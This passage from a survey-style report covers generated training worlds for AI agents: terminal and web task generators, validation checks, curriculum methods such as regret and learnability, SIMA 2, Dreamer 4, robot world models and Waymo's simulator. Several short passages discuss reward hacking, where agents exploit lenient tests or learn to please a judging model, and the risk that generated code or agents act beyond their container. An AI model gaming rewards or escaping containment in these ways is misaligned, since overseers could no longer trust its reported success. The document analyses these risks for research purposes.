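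In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 tasks for the terminal, the text window in which a user types commands. In a typical task, the agent might summarize log files or repair a configuration. A language model writes each request, together with private notes on the exact files and the expected result. Only the tests use these notes. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise.

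The gains were large on new tasks from the same generator and small elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on tasks held back from training, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on TerminalBench 2.0, a harder, human-written benchmark. The best of the three trained models reached 6.7% there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model with better tools and more turns, scored 42.8%. The gains on TerminalBench 2.0 are some evidence of transfer, but most of what the small models learned seems specific to the generated tasks.

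Other pipelines rely more on real material. *TerminalWorld* (2026) describes an agent that reconstructs the software behind recorded terminal sessions, producing environments for 5,035 tasks. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) reports 32,325 environments built from code repositories. Developers of large models also use this approach. The *GLM-5* technical report (2026) describes a pipeline that produced thousands of terminal environments.

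Copies of websites solve some practical problems for web agents. *WebHarbor* (2026) presents working copies of 153 real sites, with 3,518 tasks that include logging in, booking and buying. In its tests on the live web, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one benchmark, and changes to the sites had made 22% of another out of date. Coding agents build each copy around the tasks it has to support, because reproducing everything on a site like Amazon is impractical. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) uses a more formal method that starts from an explicit list of a site's possible states and the actions that connect them. The environment can then determine success from its own state, without an outside judge. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), the generator writes evaluators that track the variables relevant to a task, so an agent can earn reward for partial progress.

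### What a program must pass before use

A language model can write a program that crashes, sets an impossible task or counts the wrong result as success. The pipelines therefore test programs before training, usually by running them in a container, a software environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | coding errors, missing software | about 40% of candidates (Mitsides and colleagues); under 15% at the first attempt (Wang and colleagues); under 10% of container builds (*GLM-5*) |
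| The starting state is right | missing files or services | no figure |
| The success test fails before the agent acts | tests that pass automatically | no figure |
| A capable model can solve the task | impossible or unclear tasks | about half of candidates (Gandhi and colleagues) |
| A person finds that it works properly | dead buttons, mismatched pictures | 14 of 26 sites had broken or shallow interactions, and 13 had visual faults (*WebHarbor*) |

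When a program doesn't run, most pipelines return the error to the language model and ask for a correction. Gandhi and colleagues allow three rounds of correction for the container, and Wang and colleagues allow up to five for each part. Mitsides and colleagues found that repairs weren't worth the computing they took, so they request 12 levels for every 10 they need and fill any gaps with old levels.

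An environment that runs can still have bugs. Wang and colleagues asked two language models to review 100 finished environments, all of which ran. One reviewer found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs, such as an empty field, and the reviewers judged that bugs made only 14% and 11.5% of tasks, respectively, impossible to complete. During training, about 4% of attempts ended in an environment error. When an agent acts correctly but gets no reward because of a bug, it learns to avoid the correct action.

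The solvability check catches more problems. Gandhi and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 16 attempts at each task and kept the task if at least one succeeded. This also limited difficulty, since the agent never saw a task that o3 failed all 16 times. The check is better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because a test that accepts wrong answers makes it easier for o3 to pass, and the task is kept.

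Some pipelines check for such faults directly. In *Meta-Task* (2026), an agent writes each task inside a container and must run the solution and tests and check that the learner can't see the answer. *GLM-5* describes a separate agent that revises tasks to remove shortcuts. Neither paper reports how often its check fails, so it's hard to know how many faulty tests an agent could still exploit.

Another weakness is that the same source often produces both the task and its checks. In *Agent-World*, a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the tasks and the scoring code and also diagnoses the learner's failures. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) divides the work into five stages, with one agent for the solution and a separate step for the verifier, but every stage reads the same log to keep the results consistent. If the model misreads the task at the start, the solution and the test may share the mistake,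 and the test would then pass a wrong solution. *WebHarbor* addresses this with human reviewers, who compare each copy with the original site and carry out every task, over two or three rounds of one to two hours each. Reviewing 153 sites this way takes several hundred hours, which is feasible for a volunteer project but not for generating an unlimited number of worlds.

### What code offers that a neural world lacks

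The main advantage of code is that it stores the environment's state where other programs can read it, an advantage game engines also have over the Genie models. A test can check whether a file exists or an order went through. Resetting is just as simple, because the computer can restore a saved copy of the starting state. Li and colleagues note that neural worlds don't allow tests that read the state. Researchers instead use a vision model to judge whether a generated video matches its instructions, or use another network to infer the key presses from the video and compare them with the real ones.

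Wang and colleagues compared agents trained in a code-written environment with agents trained in a version where GPT-5 invented the response to each tool call. The tasks and tools were the same. Agents trained with code did better on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, though some of the margins were small. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 when trained with code and 52.5 when trained with GPT-5. The result doesn't transfer directly to Genie, which produces video rather than text, but both GPT-5 and Genie have to keep track of a world without a reliable record of it.

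Rewarding an agent still takes judgement, even when the environment's state is readable. In Agent World Model, a language model decides the final reward, using the database comparison as evidence. Agents learned less when code alone decided. Wang and colleagues attribute this to faults in the environments, which could make a correct attempt look like a failure.

People can also read the rules of a world written in code. In one OMNI-EPIC task, the robot has to press a button to lower an upright drawbridge. In the published code, the bridge starts out lying flat in the air, about 12 metres up, and moves into place when the robot touches the button. The task still works, but the world doesn't match its description, and anyone who reads the program can find and fix the mismatch. But the 1,000 environments in Agent World Model contain about two million lines of code, and nobody is likely to read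 them all.

Code-written worlds are also only as rich as their engines, and they lack the effects that Genie learns from video unless somebody programs them.

Unlike a Genie model, which returns pictures, generated Python code runs on a real computer. Unless something prevents it, the code can open files, use the network or interfere with the training process. In a terminal environment the agent also types real commands, so both the generator and the learner can act on the machine. A container reduces the danger, but some pipelines deliberately allow some outside access. The writing agent in *Meta-Task*, for example, can have a tool for downloading material from the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, which makes the tasks more realistic. Faldor and colleagues' plan to let the model install any simulator would require even broader access.

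## How does the learner's performance decide which worlds come next?

A generator can produce more worlds than a learner has time to train in, so something has to choose among them. In unsupervised environment design, a term from Dennis and colleagues, an algorithm chooses while the learner trains by setting parameters the designer left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze.

Choosing worlds at random and choosing them by minimax training both work badly. Random values rarely produce structure, because scattered blocks hardly ever line up into a corridor. Minimax training rewards the algorithm for making the learner's score as low as possible. The surest way to do that is to wall off the goal, and a learner learns nothing from a maze that has no solution. Dennis and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulated hopping robot, where a second network applied disturbing forces to the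 joints. Once the cap on those forces came off, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing worlds by regret, the gap between the best return anyone could get in a world and the return the learner gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is one setting of the free parameters, which defines one world. U is the expected return, π is the learner's current policy, and π* is the best policy for that world.

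Suppose an algorithm has to choose among three worlds for the household robot. In the easy world, one plate stands beside an open cupboard. In the middle world, four plates lie around the kitchen. In the impossible world, the cupboard is locked and there is no key.

| World | Best return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

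An algorithm that maximizes regret picks the middle world, where the robot has the most room to improve. One that looks for the lowest score picks the impossible world, where every policy earns 0, so the robot can't tell better actions from worse ones.

Dennis and colleagues proved that a policy that minimizes its worst regret will succeed in every world where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that the rewards for success and failure lie far enough apart. Training produces such a policy if it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither the learner nor its opponents can gain by changing their own behaviour. Competing networks often fail to settle at such a point, so the theorem is a good reason to try regret but little help in predicting how a particular training run will turn out.

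### Estimating the best return

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, instead estimates regret using a second agent that plays in the same worlds as the learner. Both agents make several attempts, and the estimate is the second agent's highest return minus the learner's average. This difference is the reward for the network that builds the worlds. An unsolvable world, such as one with a locked cupboard, gives the network no reward because both agents score 0. If the agents score more for finishing faster, the network's reward is highest for the easiest world that the second agent can solve and the learner can't, so the difficulty tends to rise gradually.

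PAIRED worked fairly well in mazes. In a human-designed labyrinth that no agent had trained in, its learner reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and none after domain randomization. In another maze it succeeded in 18% of trials, and the other two methods never did. But the second agent is also still learning, and if neither agent can solve a difficult world, the world's estimated regret is zero, the same as for an impossible one. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) add in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that networks trained to build worlds tend to lose variety, and that simpler methods, which generate worlds at random and replay the useful ones, usually do better.

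Replay methods score each world using the learner's own history. One common estimate of regret, Maximum Monte Carlo, is the highest return the learner has achieved in a world minus the return it currently expects, averaged over the steps of an episode. If the robot once shelved all four plates, for a return of 1, and now expects 0.4, its estimated regret is 0.6. If its best attempt earned only 0.5, the estimate is 0.1, although the true regret hasn't changed. The other common estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better than expected the learner did, counting steps that went worse than expected as zero. Samvelyan calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for the field, since it can direct training towards worlds where the learner merely had bad luck.

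In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss was only a little better. Replay methods that used these scores therefore spent much of their time on levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent, which could see only part of its surroundings, was bad at predicting its own return.

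This test supported the idea of regret more than it supported the estimates. When the researchers scored levels by the agent's failure rate and admitted only solvable ones, which comes close to true regret, training went as well as with the best method they tried. Without the solvability check, training went badly because the algorithm kept choosing impossible levels, as the three-world example predicts.

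### Choosing without the best return

Rutherford and colleagues' own method scores each level by learnability instead of using the best return. Learnability is the same p(1 − p) that Mitsides and colleagues calculate from the learner's success rate p. If the returns in the three-world example are success rates, the easy world scores about 0.05, the middle world 0.24 and the impossible world 0. With its default settings, the method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of the training levels from those. In all the domains where the team compared them, it beat the established replay methods on the levels where each method's agents did worst. However, it needs many extra trial runs, and it requires tasks that an agent either completes or fails.

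Learnability misses worlds that are solvable but that the learner has never solved. In a fourth world where the best return is 1 and the robot has never scored anything, regret would be 1, higher than in any of the other three, but learnability would be 0. Mead and colleagues start from regret but end up missing the same kind of world. They estimate regret from moments when the learner reached a promising position and then did badly, since the best return must be at least as high as the return that position promised. But a learner can overrate its position in an impossible world, so they set the score of every world it has never solved to zero, which excludes very hard worlds along with impossible ones.

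Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, examined records from a version of Mitsides and colleagues' system with a smaller language model. Of the levels the learner passed the first time it trained on them, 58% became eligible as a basis for new levels, compared with only 7.5% of those it failed the first time. A level introduced too early may therefore lead to few new levels, even if the learner could have passed it later.

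A different approach measures the learner's improvement. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) takes the term "learning progress" from work by Oudeyer and colleagues in 2007. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) define it in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* as the learner's performance on a task after some further training minus its performance before. Future progress is unknown, so most methods use recent progress. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), which trained agents in Minecraft, keeps two running averages of the success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that reacts slowly. If the quick average in the middle world is 0.4 and the slow one is 0.3, learning progress is 0.1. Once the robot masters the world, the difference falls to zero. Some methods ignore the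 sign of the change, so that the learner also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

The learner never makes progress in an impossible world, so this method ignores that world even when the best possible return is unknown. But the learner also shows no progress on a task it has not yet begun to solve. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives the example of a task B that becomes learnable only after some practice on task A. At first the learner scores zero on both, so the method divides the learner's time equally and wastes half of it on B.

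Pappalardo and colleagues also show that practising whatever is improving fastest is the best choice if all tasks matter equally, practising one task doesn't affect the others, and it doesn't change how fast the learner learns later. But the point of a curriculum is that practising one task helps with another. So before training, they had a language model judge which of 256 goals in Craftax would help with which others and which had to be reached first. They then combined these judgments with learning progress. The gains were largest when the aim was to reach one particular goal, and they extended to some goals on which learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. Across all 256 goals, the gains were modest for a learner limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole behaviours it had already learned.

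### POET's pass marks

POET, an algorithm that generates obstacle courses for walking robots, uses fixed score thresholds. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) give a robot points for moving forward and deduct 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points. Once a course's robot scores 200, POET can create variants of the course by making small random changes to its parameters, such as widening a gap by 0.4 units. Under the minimum criterion, POET keeps a variant only if the score on it is between 50 and 300, which excludes impossible and trivial courses.

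POET also tests whether a robot from one course does better on another than the robot already training there, and if so, copies it there. Robots did better on hard courses when they reached them gradually. When the researchers trained robots from scratch on three of the hardest courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's robots scored above 230 on all three. Many of the robots trained from scratch had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling.

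The drawback is that people have to choose the score range. A range of 50 to 300 suits this walker and this reward, but it would be meaningless for a robot that earns 1 per plate. Wang and colleagues also gave each parameter a maximum: 10 units for a gap, 5 for a stump and nine steps for a staircase. POET can't exceed these limits, however skilled the robots become.

### Why generated worlds make this harder

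In a simple maze, a program can calculate the shortest route and therefore the best possible return. This is seldom possible in a generated world. Mitsides and colleagues describe exact regret as intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires finding the best policy for every level. In a code-written environment, one successful attempt by a strong model at least proves that the task is possible, and the Endless Terminals pipeline uses OpenAI's o3 for this purpose. A failed attempt could mean that the task is impossible, that it is just difficult, or that the success test is wrong.

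Neural worlds pose two more problems. They have no stored state for a planning program to search, and their outcomes can vary by chance. If the model sometimes draws the cupboard door as locked and sometimes as open from the same starting picture, the highest return on record reflects a lucky run that no policy could repeat reliably, so the estimated regret is too high.

Learnability fails here too. If the door is locked at random half the time and the robot shelves the plates whenever it can, its success rate stays at 0.5. The world then gets the highest possible learnability score, 0.25, even though the robot has nothing left to learn there. Rutherford and colleagues tested the measure only in worlds where the same action always has the same result. Learning progress would probably work better, since a constant success rate counts as no progress.

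### When the parameters become a prompt or a program

When a language model writes the next world as a text prompt or a program, the designer no longer lists what can vary. The algorithm chooses among all the worlds that the model might write and the generator can produce. One could still call this set Θ, but nobody can inspect it, and there is no obvious way to sample uniformly from it.

Sygkounas (2026) goes furthest in this direction. In *COvolve*, language models write both the environments and the policies as Python programs, without a predefined set of tasks. One side writes environments meant to expose weaknesses in the policies, and the other writes policies meant to cope with them. To keep old skills, the system calculates the best mixture of all policies so far against all environments so far.

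The scores still work, because p(1 − p) and learning progress depend only on the learner's results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly applies regret to language models, defining it as the gap between two models' returns on a generated question. The designer's influence changes more, because leaving people off a list of parameters keeps them out of the world, but with a program the designer has to ask for this in the prompt or check for it afterwards. A score based on the learner's results could then repeatedly select a world that breaks the rule.

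A designer can let a language model choose the next task from a fixed list. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) gave a video-language model recordings of agents playing StarCraft battles and asked it to recommend the next task. A separate program matched the answer to the closest valid task name, so the model could never add a task of its own. In one case the agents had lost every match, so the task's learnability would have been zero, but the video showed them outnumbering the enemy before they lost the advantage. The model recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

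How much a language model adds is less clear where people already understand the task well. Zhu and colleagues used fixed rules to build a curriculum for Craftax that works through the game's known achievements, starts practice from positions the learner has already reached and adjusts the difficulty. Their agents reached a mean return of 46.70, compared with 41.91 for ordinary training. Their score falls between the results Mitsides and colleagues reported with their two largest language models. But Zhu and colleagues had to supply the game's recipes and specify which achievements depend on which others, so a language model may be most useful where nobody has written this information down.

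### A learner that redesigns its own environment

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose its worlds. After each round of training, their language model used a report on its failures to set the parameters for the next round. The learner therefore influences the choice about as directly as it can, but the range of worlds is small.

The worlds are puzzles on square grids, from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10 cells. Two or more figures each have to reach their own goal without stepping into a hole or colliding, and a figure may wait for a turn to let another pass. The learner, Qwen3-4B, reads the puzzle and writes out a path for each figure. A program checks the answer against eight rules, and any violation reduces the accuracy reward to 0. A valid answer earns

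R = 1 − 0.7 × c / c_max

where c is the number of steps beyond the reference solution and c_max is twice the length of that solution. If the reference takes 10 steps and the learner takes 14, the reward is 0.86. It never falls below 0.3 for a valid answer, though a separate penalty discourages very long responses. Because a path-planning algorithm supplies the reference solutions, this is one of the rare generated environments in which the best return is known.

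The learner can change 24 numbers, three for each of the eight grid sizes: the share of training puzzles with that size, the fraction of cells that are holes (up to half), and the share of puzzles in which a figure has to wait. Each round contains 4,000 puzzles with two figures each, and the first round uses random settings. When the learner proposes new settings, a program adjusts them to satisfy the generator's constraints. The learner can't change the reward or the validation puzzles.

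Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the report that the learner reads. The best one contained

- the number of failures of each kind, such as collisions and falls into holes, for each grid size
- general advice, for example to master simple tasks before harder ones
- earlier settings and their results, without the random settings of the first round
- the current stage of training.

After three rounds, the team tested the learner on puzzles with three, four and five figures, which it had never trained on.

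| Valid solutions (%) | 3 figures | 4 figures | 5 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 14.83 | 3.43 | 1.44 |
| Trained on one random configuration | 40.42 | 26.67 | 15.11 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B sets the parameters | 45.21 | 27.62 | 16.00 |
| Current learner sets the parameters | 51.67 | 33.14 | 18.67 |
| Same, with full details of the training algorithm | 38.83 | 24.76 | 14.22 |
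| Kimi-K2.5 | 46.17 | 26.95 | 13.47 |
| Grok-4.2 | 33.42 | 23.43 | 12.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.50 | 17.05 | 9.11 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24.50 | 12.95 | 4.78 |

Redesigning the environment improved results by 3.6 to 11.3 percentage points over training on one random configuration. The share of puzzles with an optimal solution also rose, for example from 26.08% to 31.67% with three figures. The current learner designed better environments than the untrained model, which allocated its entire budget in the first redesign to grids of 6 by 6 or smaller. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the puzzles improved the model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses.

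The settings look sensible. In its first redesign, the learner made only 200 of the puzzles (5%) 10-by-10 grids. In its second, it cut that number to 120 and increased the number of 7-by-7 puzzles from 600 to 700. Chen and colleagues interpret this as concentrating on puzzles just within the learner's ability, much as an algorithm that selected puzzles by learnability would.

The results were sensitive to what the learner read. When the report included full details of the training algorithm, the outcome was worse than with a single random configuration. Including the learner's summary of its earlier reasoning also hurt the results, because the learner kept following the summary when the failure counts supported a different choice.

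The comparison with larger models shows that a small model trained on the puzzles can beat large models that weren't. The paper suggests more than this, since its introduction describes GPT and Gemini as rival environment designers, but its tables report only how well they solve the puzzles. Whether GPT-5.4 would have chosen better training puzzles for Qwen3-4B remains untested.

The random configuration is also a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues did not compare the learner's choices with settings chosen by learnability or learning progress, or with new random settings each round. Any of these comparisons would have shown whether the improvement came from the learner's diagnosis or just from changing the puzzles. The closest substitute is the version with the untrained designer, which produces a little under half of the gain with three figures and a smaller share with four or five.

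## Do skills learned in a neural world carry over to other worlds?

An agent that trains in a neural world may learn skills that work elsewhere or habits that suit only one generator's pictures. The household robot's designer needs to know which, because the robot has to work in real kitchens. The answer also affects how much the designer's limits matter, since a bad habit learned from a forbidden scene does more harm if it carries over to a real flat.

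*SIMA 2*, from December 2025, reports an experiment in which an agent trained in some of Genie 3's worlds and was tested in others. But a skill can carry over from one neural world to another and still be useless outside them. Minecraft and physical robots provide better evidence of whether skills transfer outside neural worlds.

### How SIMA 2 trains itself

SIMA 2 could already follow instructions in games before its self-improvement stage began. It started as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and learned mostly from recordings of people playing games, together with their key presses and written instructions. It then went through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic success tests. Without any of this training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored game tasks used to evaluate SIMA 2, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

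Self-improvement uses three Gemini models: a task setter, an agent and a reward model. The task setter receives the current state of the game and gives an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there, such as picking up some sticks. The agent attempts the task, and the reward model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can also receive the agent's results and choose tasks that practice the agent's weaker skills.

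The team adjusted the rubric's wording until its scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings. The paper doesn't report how closely they matched or explain how training uses the scores, for example whether the agent ignores its low-scoring attempts or learns to avoid them.

### The results in ASKA

The team first tried this in ASKA, a conventional video game about building a Viking village, which the agent had never trained on. They used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter and opening the workshop hut's menu, so that any improvement in the results would not come from a change of tasks. At first the agent succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training it succeeded on all of them, and it scored higher on average than people who had played the game for hours.

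However, the reward model that trained the agent also produced these scores. Training reinforces whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, even when the score is wrong, so some of the gain may come from attempts that Gemini mistakenly scored as successful. The comparison with people is even weaker, because the rubric penalises unnecessary actions and the agent had practised under it, while the human players presumably had not.

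For at least some tasks in ASKA, the team had a more independent test, which used programs that detect success from text on the screen. The team used it to compare SIMA 2, before self-improvement, with its predecessor, but the paper doesn't give the self-improved agent's results.

A second experiment in ASKA is more convincing. This time the task setter chose the tasks, prompted to focus on skills that help a player progress. The agent had struggled with the crafting menu, which looks quite different from the menus in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter assigned more practice. People then gave the agent step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game's technology tree. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Anyone can check in the game whether a shelter was built, so this result depends much less on Gemini's judgement.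 But the agent was trained and tested in the same game, so the result is evidence of learning, not of transfer.

### From city streets to forests

The Genie 3 experiment used generated urban worlds for training and generated natural worlds only for testing. One training task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. After training on its own scored attempts, the agent improved on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

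The Gemini reward model is the only evaluator the paper names for this experiment. The agent may have become better at navigating or better at producing videos that Gemini scores highly, and either ability could carry over from a street to a forest.

Even if the gains are real, they may not carry over to other worlds, because Genie 3 generated every world in the experiment. Its streets and forests probably share features such as how far a key press moves the view and how the scene drifts over time. An agent that got used to these would do better in a generated forest without having learned anything useful in a real one. One way to check this would be to test the agent trained in Genie 3's cities in Minecraft, where the game's own records show whether a task is complete, but the paper reports no such test.

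The paper does report transfer in the opposite direction. Before it had trained in any neural world, SIMA 2 could already walk to named landmarks in Genie 3's photorealistic scenes, although the paper gives only examples of this, not a success rate. The agent also completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game it had not trained on. Skills from ordinary games seem to work in neural worlds, but the paper does not establish whether skills from neural worlds work in ordinary games.

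The Genie 3 tasks were mainly about navigation. This may be because Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) note in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

The experiment was also less self-directed than the one with the task setter in ASKA. Researchers chose how to split the worlds, and the paper does not describe the agent's results affecting what Genie 3 generated. The SIMA team calls the experiment a "preliminary working example" of an agent learning within a universal world model.

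No later training result for SIMA or Genie 4 appears to be public. Google DeepMind lists one future application of Genie 4 as providing worlds where agents such as SIMA can learn new skills, and it describes its robotics work with the model as exploratory.

### From a model of Minecraft to Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to find diamonds in Minecraft without connecting it to the game during training. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find one, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because the player first has to gather materials and make a series of tools. The agent learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard inputs, which contractors had produced for an earlier project.

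Training had three stages. First, the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. They then added a policy that imitates the contractors and a reward model that predicts when a task is complete, based on events logged in the recordings. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, starting each run from a recorded moment of real play. The policy chose the actions, the world model generated what followed, and the reward model scored the result.

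Each update depends on the advantage of an action:

A = R − v

Here R is the estimated return after the action, based on the practice run, and v is the return the agent expected beforehand. Training makes the action more likely when A is zero or more and less likely when A is negative. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the contractors, so that practice refines the behaviour learned from them.

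The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes that started in random worlds. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of the episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the contractors, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

Dreamer 4 had two advantages in that comparison. It practised in the world model, and it started from a network that had learned to predict Minecraft video. The policy was also tested before this practice, which separates the two effects. Practice made it more successful and faster, so at least some of what the agent learned in the world model carried over. Minecraft itself determined each success, so errors in the world model could not inflate the results.

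The world model was a far from perfect copy of the game. People who played inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, but its memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. It was still useful because the agent practised short skills there. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 20 actions per second, a reward one minute away counts for only about 3% as much as an immediate one. A fixed sequence of prompts gave the agent each intermediate task in turn, so it didn't have to work out the route to a diamond. The household robot could perhaps learn to open a cupboard or lift a plate similarly, while a separate plan determined the order.

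Dreamer 4 shows that skills learned in a world model of Minecraft can carry over to the actual game. Hafner and colleagues did not test whether the agent could use those skills in a different game, but they found that the world model itself could generalize. Given recorded actions only from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it could still predict the effects of actions in two very different regions that it had seen only on video. On one measure of image accuracy, it achieved 76% of the benefit of having recorded actions for every region. This could make it easier to build practice worlds for places where nobody has recorded any actions.

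### Physical robots

Robots can't easily learn everything by trial and error on hardware, since each failed attempt takes time and may break something. Several groups have used world models for some of the practice, then counted how often the physical robot succeeded. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) describes a policy that imitated demonstrations, then improved through reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. *WEVO* (2026) compares practice in a video world model with practice on the robot itself. *WorldSample* (2026) mixes real and generated experience and compares the result with HIL-SERL, a method that learns on the real robot.

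| Study | Tasks | Compared with | Success without the world model | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | imitation alone | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| *WEVO* | 3 | practice on the robot | 48% | 75% |
| *WorldSample* | 5 | HIL-SERL | 56% | 82% |

The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, success rose from 33.3% to 83.3% on a task with a cup and from 95% to 100% on a task with a duck, where there was little room for improvement.

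The comparison in *WEVO* is the most informative, because the world model learned from the same robot recordings as the policy that practised on hardware. The world model then supplied 480 more practice attempts without using the robot, so the advantage came from more practice on the same real data. But the learning algorithm mattered about as much as where the policy practised. Another algorithm, used in the same world model, averaged only about 52%.

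The world model in *WEVO* also produced better policies than LEGS, a more conventional simulator. The researchers think this is because LEGS's images look less like what the robot's camera sees. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite for software tools, where environments written in code gave better training, perhaps because code can reproduce a database more faithfully than a camera image.

A learned world can also make a robot worse if it doesn't respond correctly to the robot's commands. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models, WorldSync and Ctrl-World, using the same starting policy and amount of practice. Practice with WorldSync improved the robot on all four real tasks. With Ctrl-World, the robot either failed to improve or got worse at packing boxes and collecting pens. Final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with WorldSync.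 Each rate comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point gap is only three trials and could easily be luck on a single task, but WorldSync had the higher rate on all four.

*GroundedDream* (2026) similarly reports that practice in a world model raised real-world success by about 8 points over imitation, and by 20 points after the researchers corrected the model's physics.

These world models also needed data from the robot they were meant to simulate. *WorldSample* found that a pretrained video model made poor predictions for its robot until the model was adapted to it. The world model in *GroundedDream* learned from 80 recordings of the real robot. Some groups also keep updating the world model as the policy changes. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a first round of practice raised success on two real tasks by 23.4% and 13.3%, and refining the world model and the policy in turn added another 13.3% on average.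 The policy in *World-Gymnast* (2026) reached 95% success at closing a drawer after the researchers updated its world model with new data.

The household robot would therefore probably benefit from practising in a model of its owner's kitchen, built partly from its own recordings. These studies provide much less evidence about whether practising in imaginary kitchens generated by Genie would prepare a robot to work in a real one.

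### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has come closest to using a Genie model for a product that operates in the physical world. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator it built by training Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene through the car's driving, the layout of the road and its traffic, or text. They can replay a recorded drive with the car on a different route, convert an ordinary dashcam video into a scene for all the car's sensors, or generate events the fleet has never recorded, such as meeting an elephant.

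The announcement includes no measurement of how the simulator affects driving. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated worlds to train its technology on unusual situations. Two months earlier, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described how Waymo trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a model called the Critic evaluates the driving. The Genie-based model now generates realistic environments for Waymo's simulation, so it probably contributes to this training, but Waymo hasn't said how much.

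Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo, when asked about the simulator's realism, cited internal benchmarks and its fleet's safety record. The company's own research found ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. This is good evidence about the cars' safety, but it can't show how much one simulator contributed, particularly one that Waymo had announced less than three weeks earlier.

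Outside experts told Axios they worried about companies using AI systems to check other AI systems. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. "Where's the ground truth?" asked Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars. The concern resembles the problem with SIMA 2's scores in ASKA. Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model, so they could share a mistake that never shows up in simulation.

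Waymo has a check that SIMA 2 lacked, because its cars drive on real roads every day and the Critic also flags poor driving there. The company says that no amount of simulation can replace this experience. But real driving is least useful for checking the scenes that Genie 3 adds. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, Waymo has no recording to compare with the generated scene.

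## Which of the designer's limits survive when a model makes the environment?

A designer who replaces a hand-built simulator with a generator can still limit which actions the agent can take and how long an episode lasts, because ordinary software outside the generator enforces both. Limits on what a world contains, how it behaves and how hard it is are usually no longer strictly enforced. The reward depends on another model's judgement, and containment depends on where the generated code runs.

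### Actions and episode length

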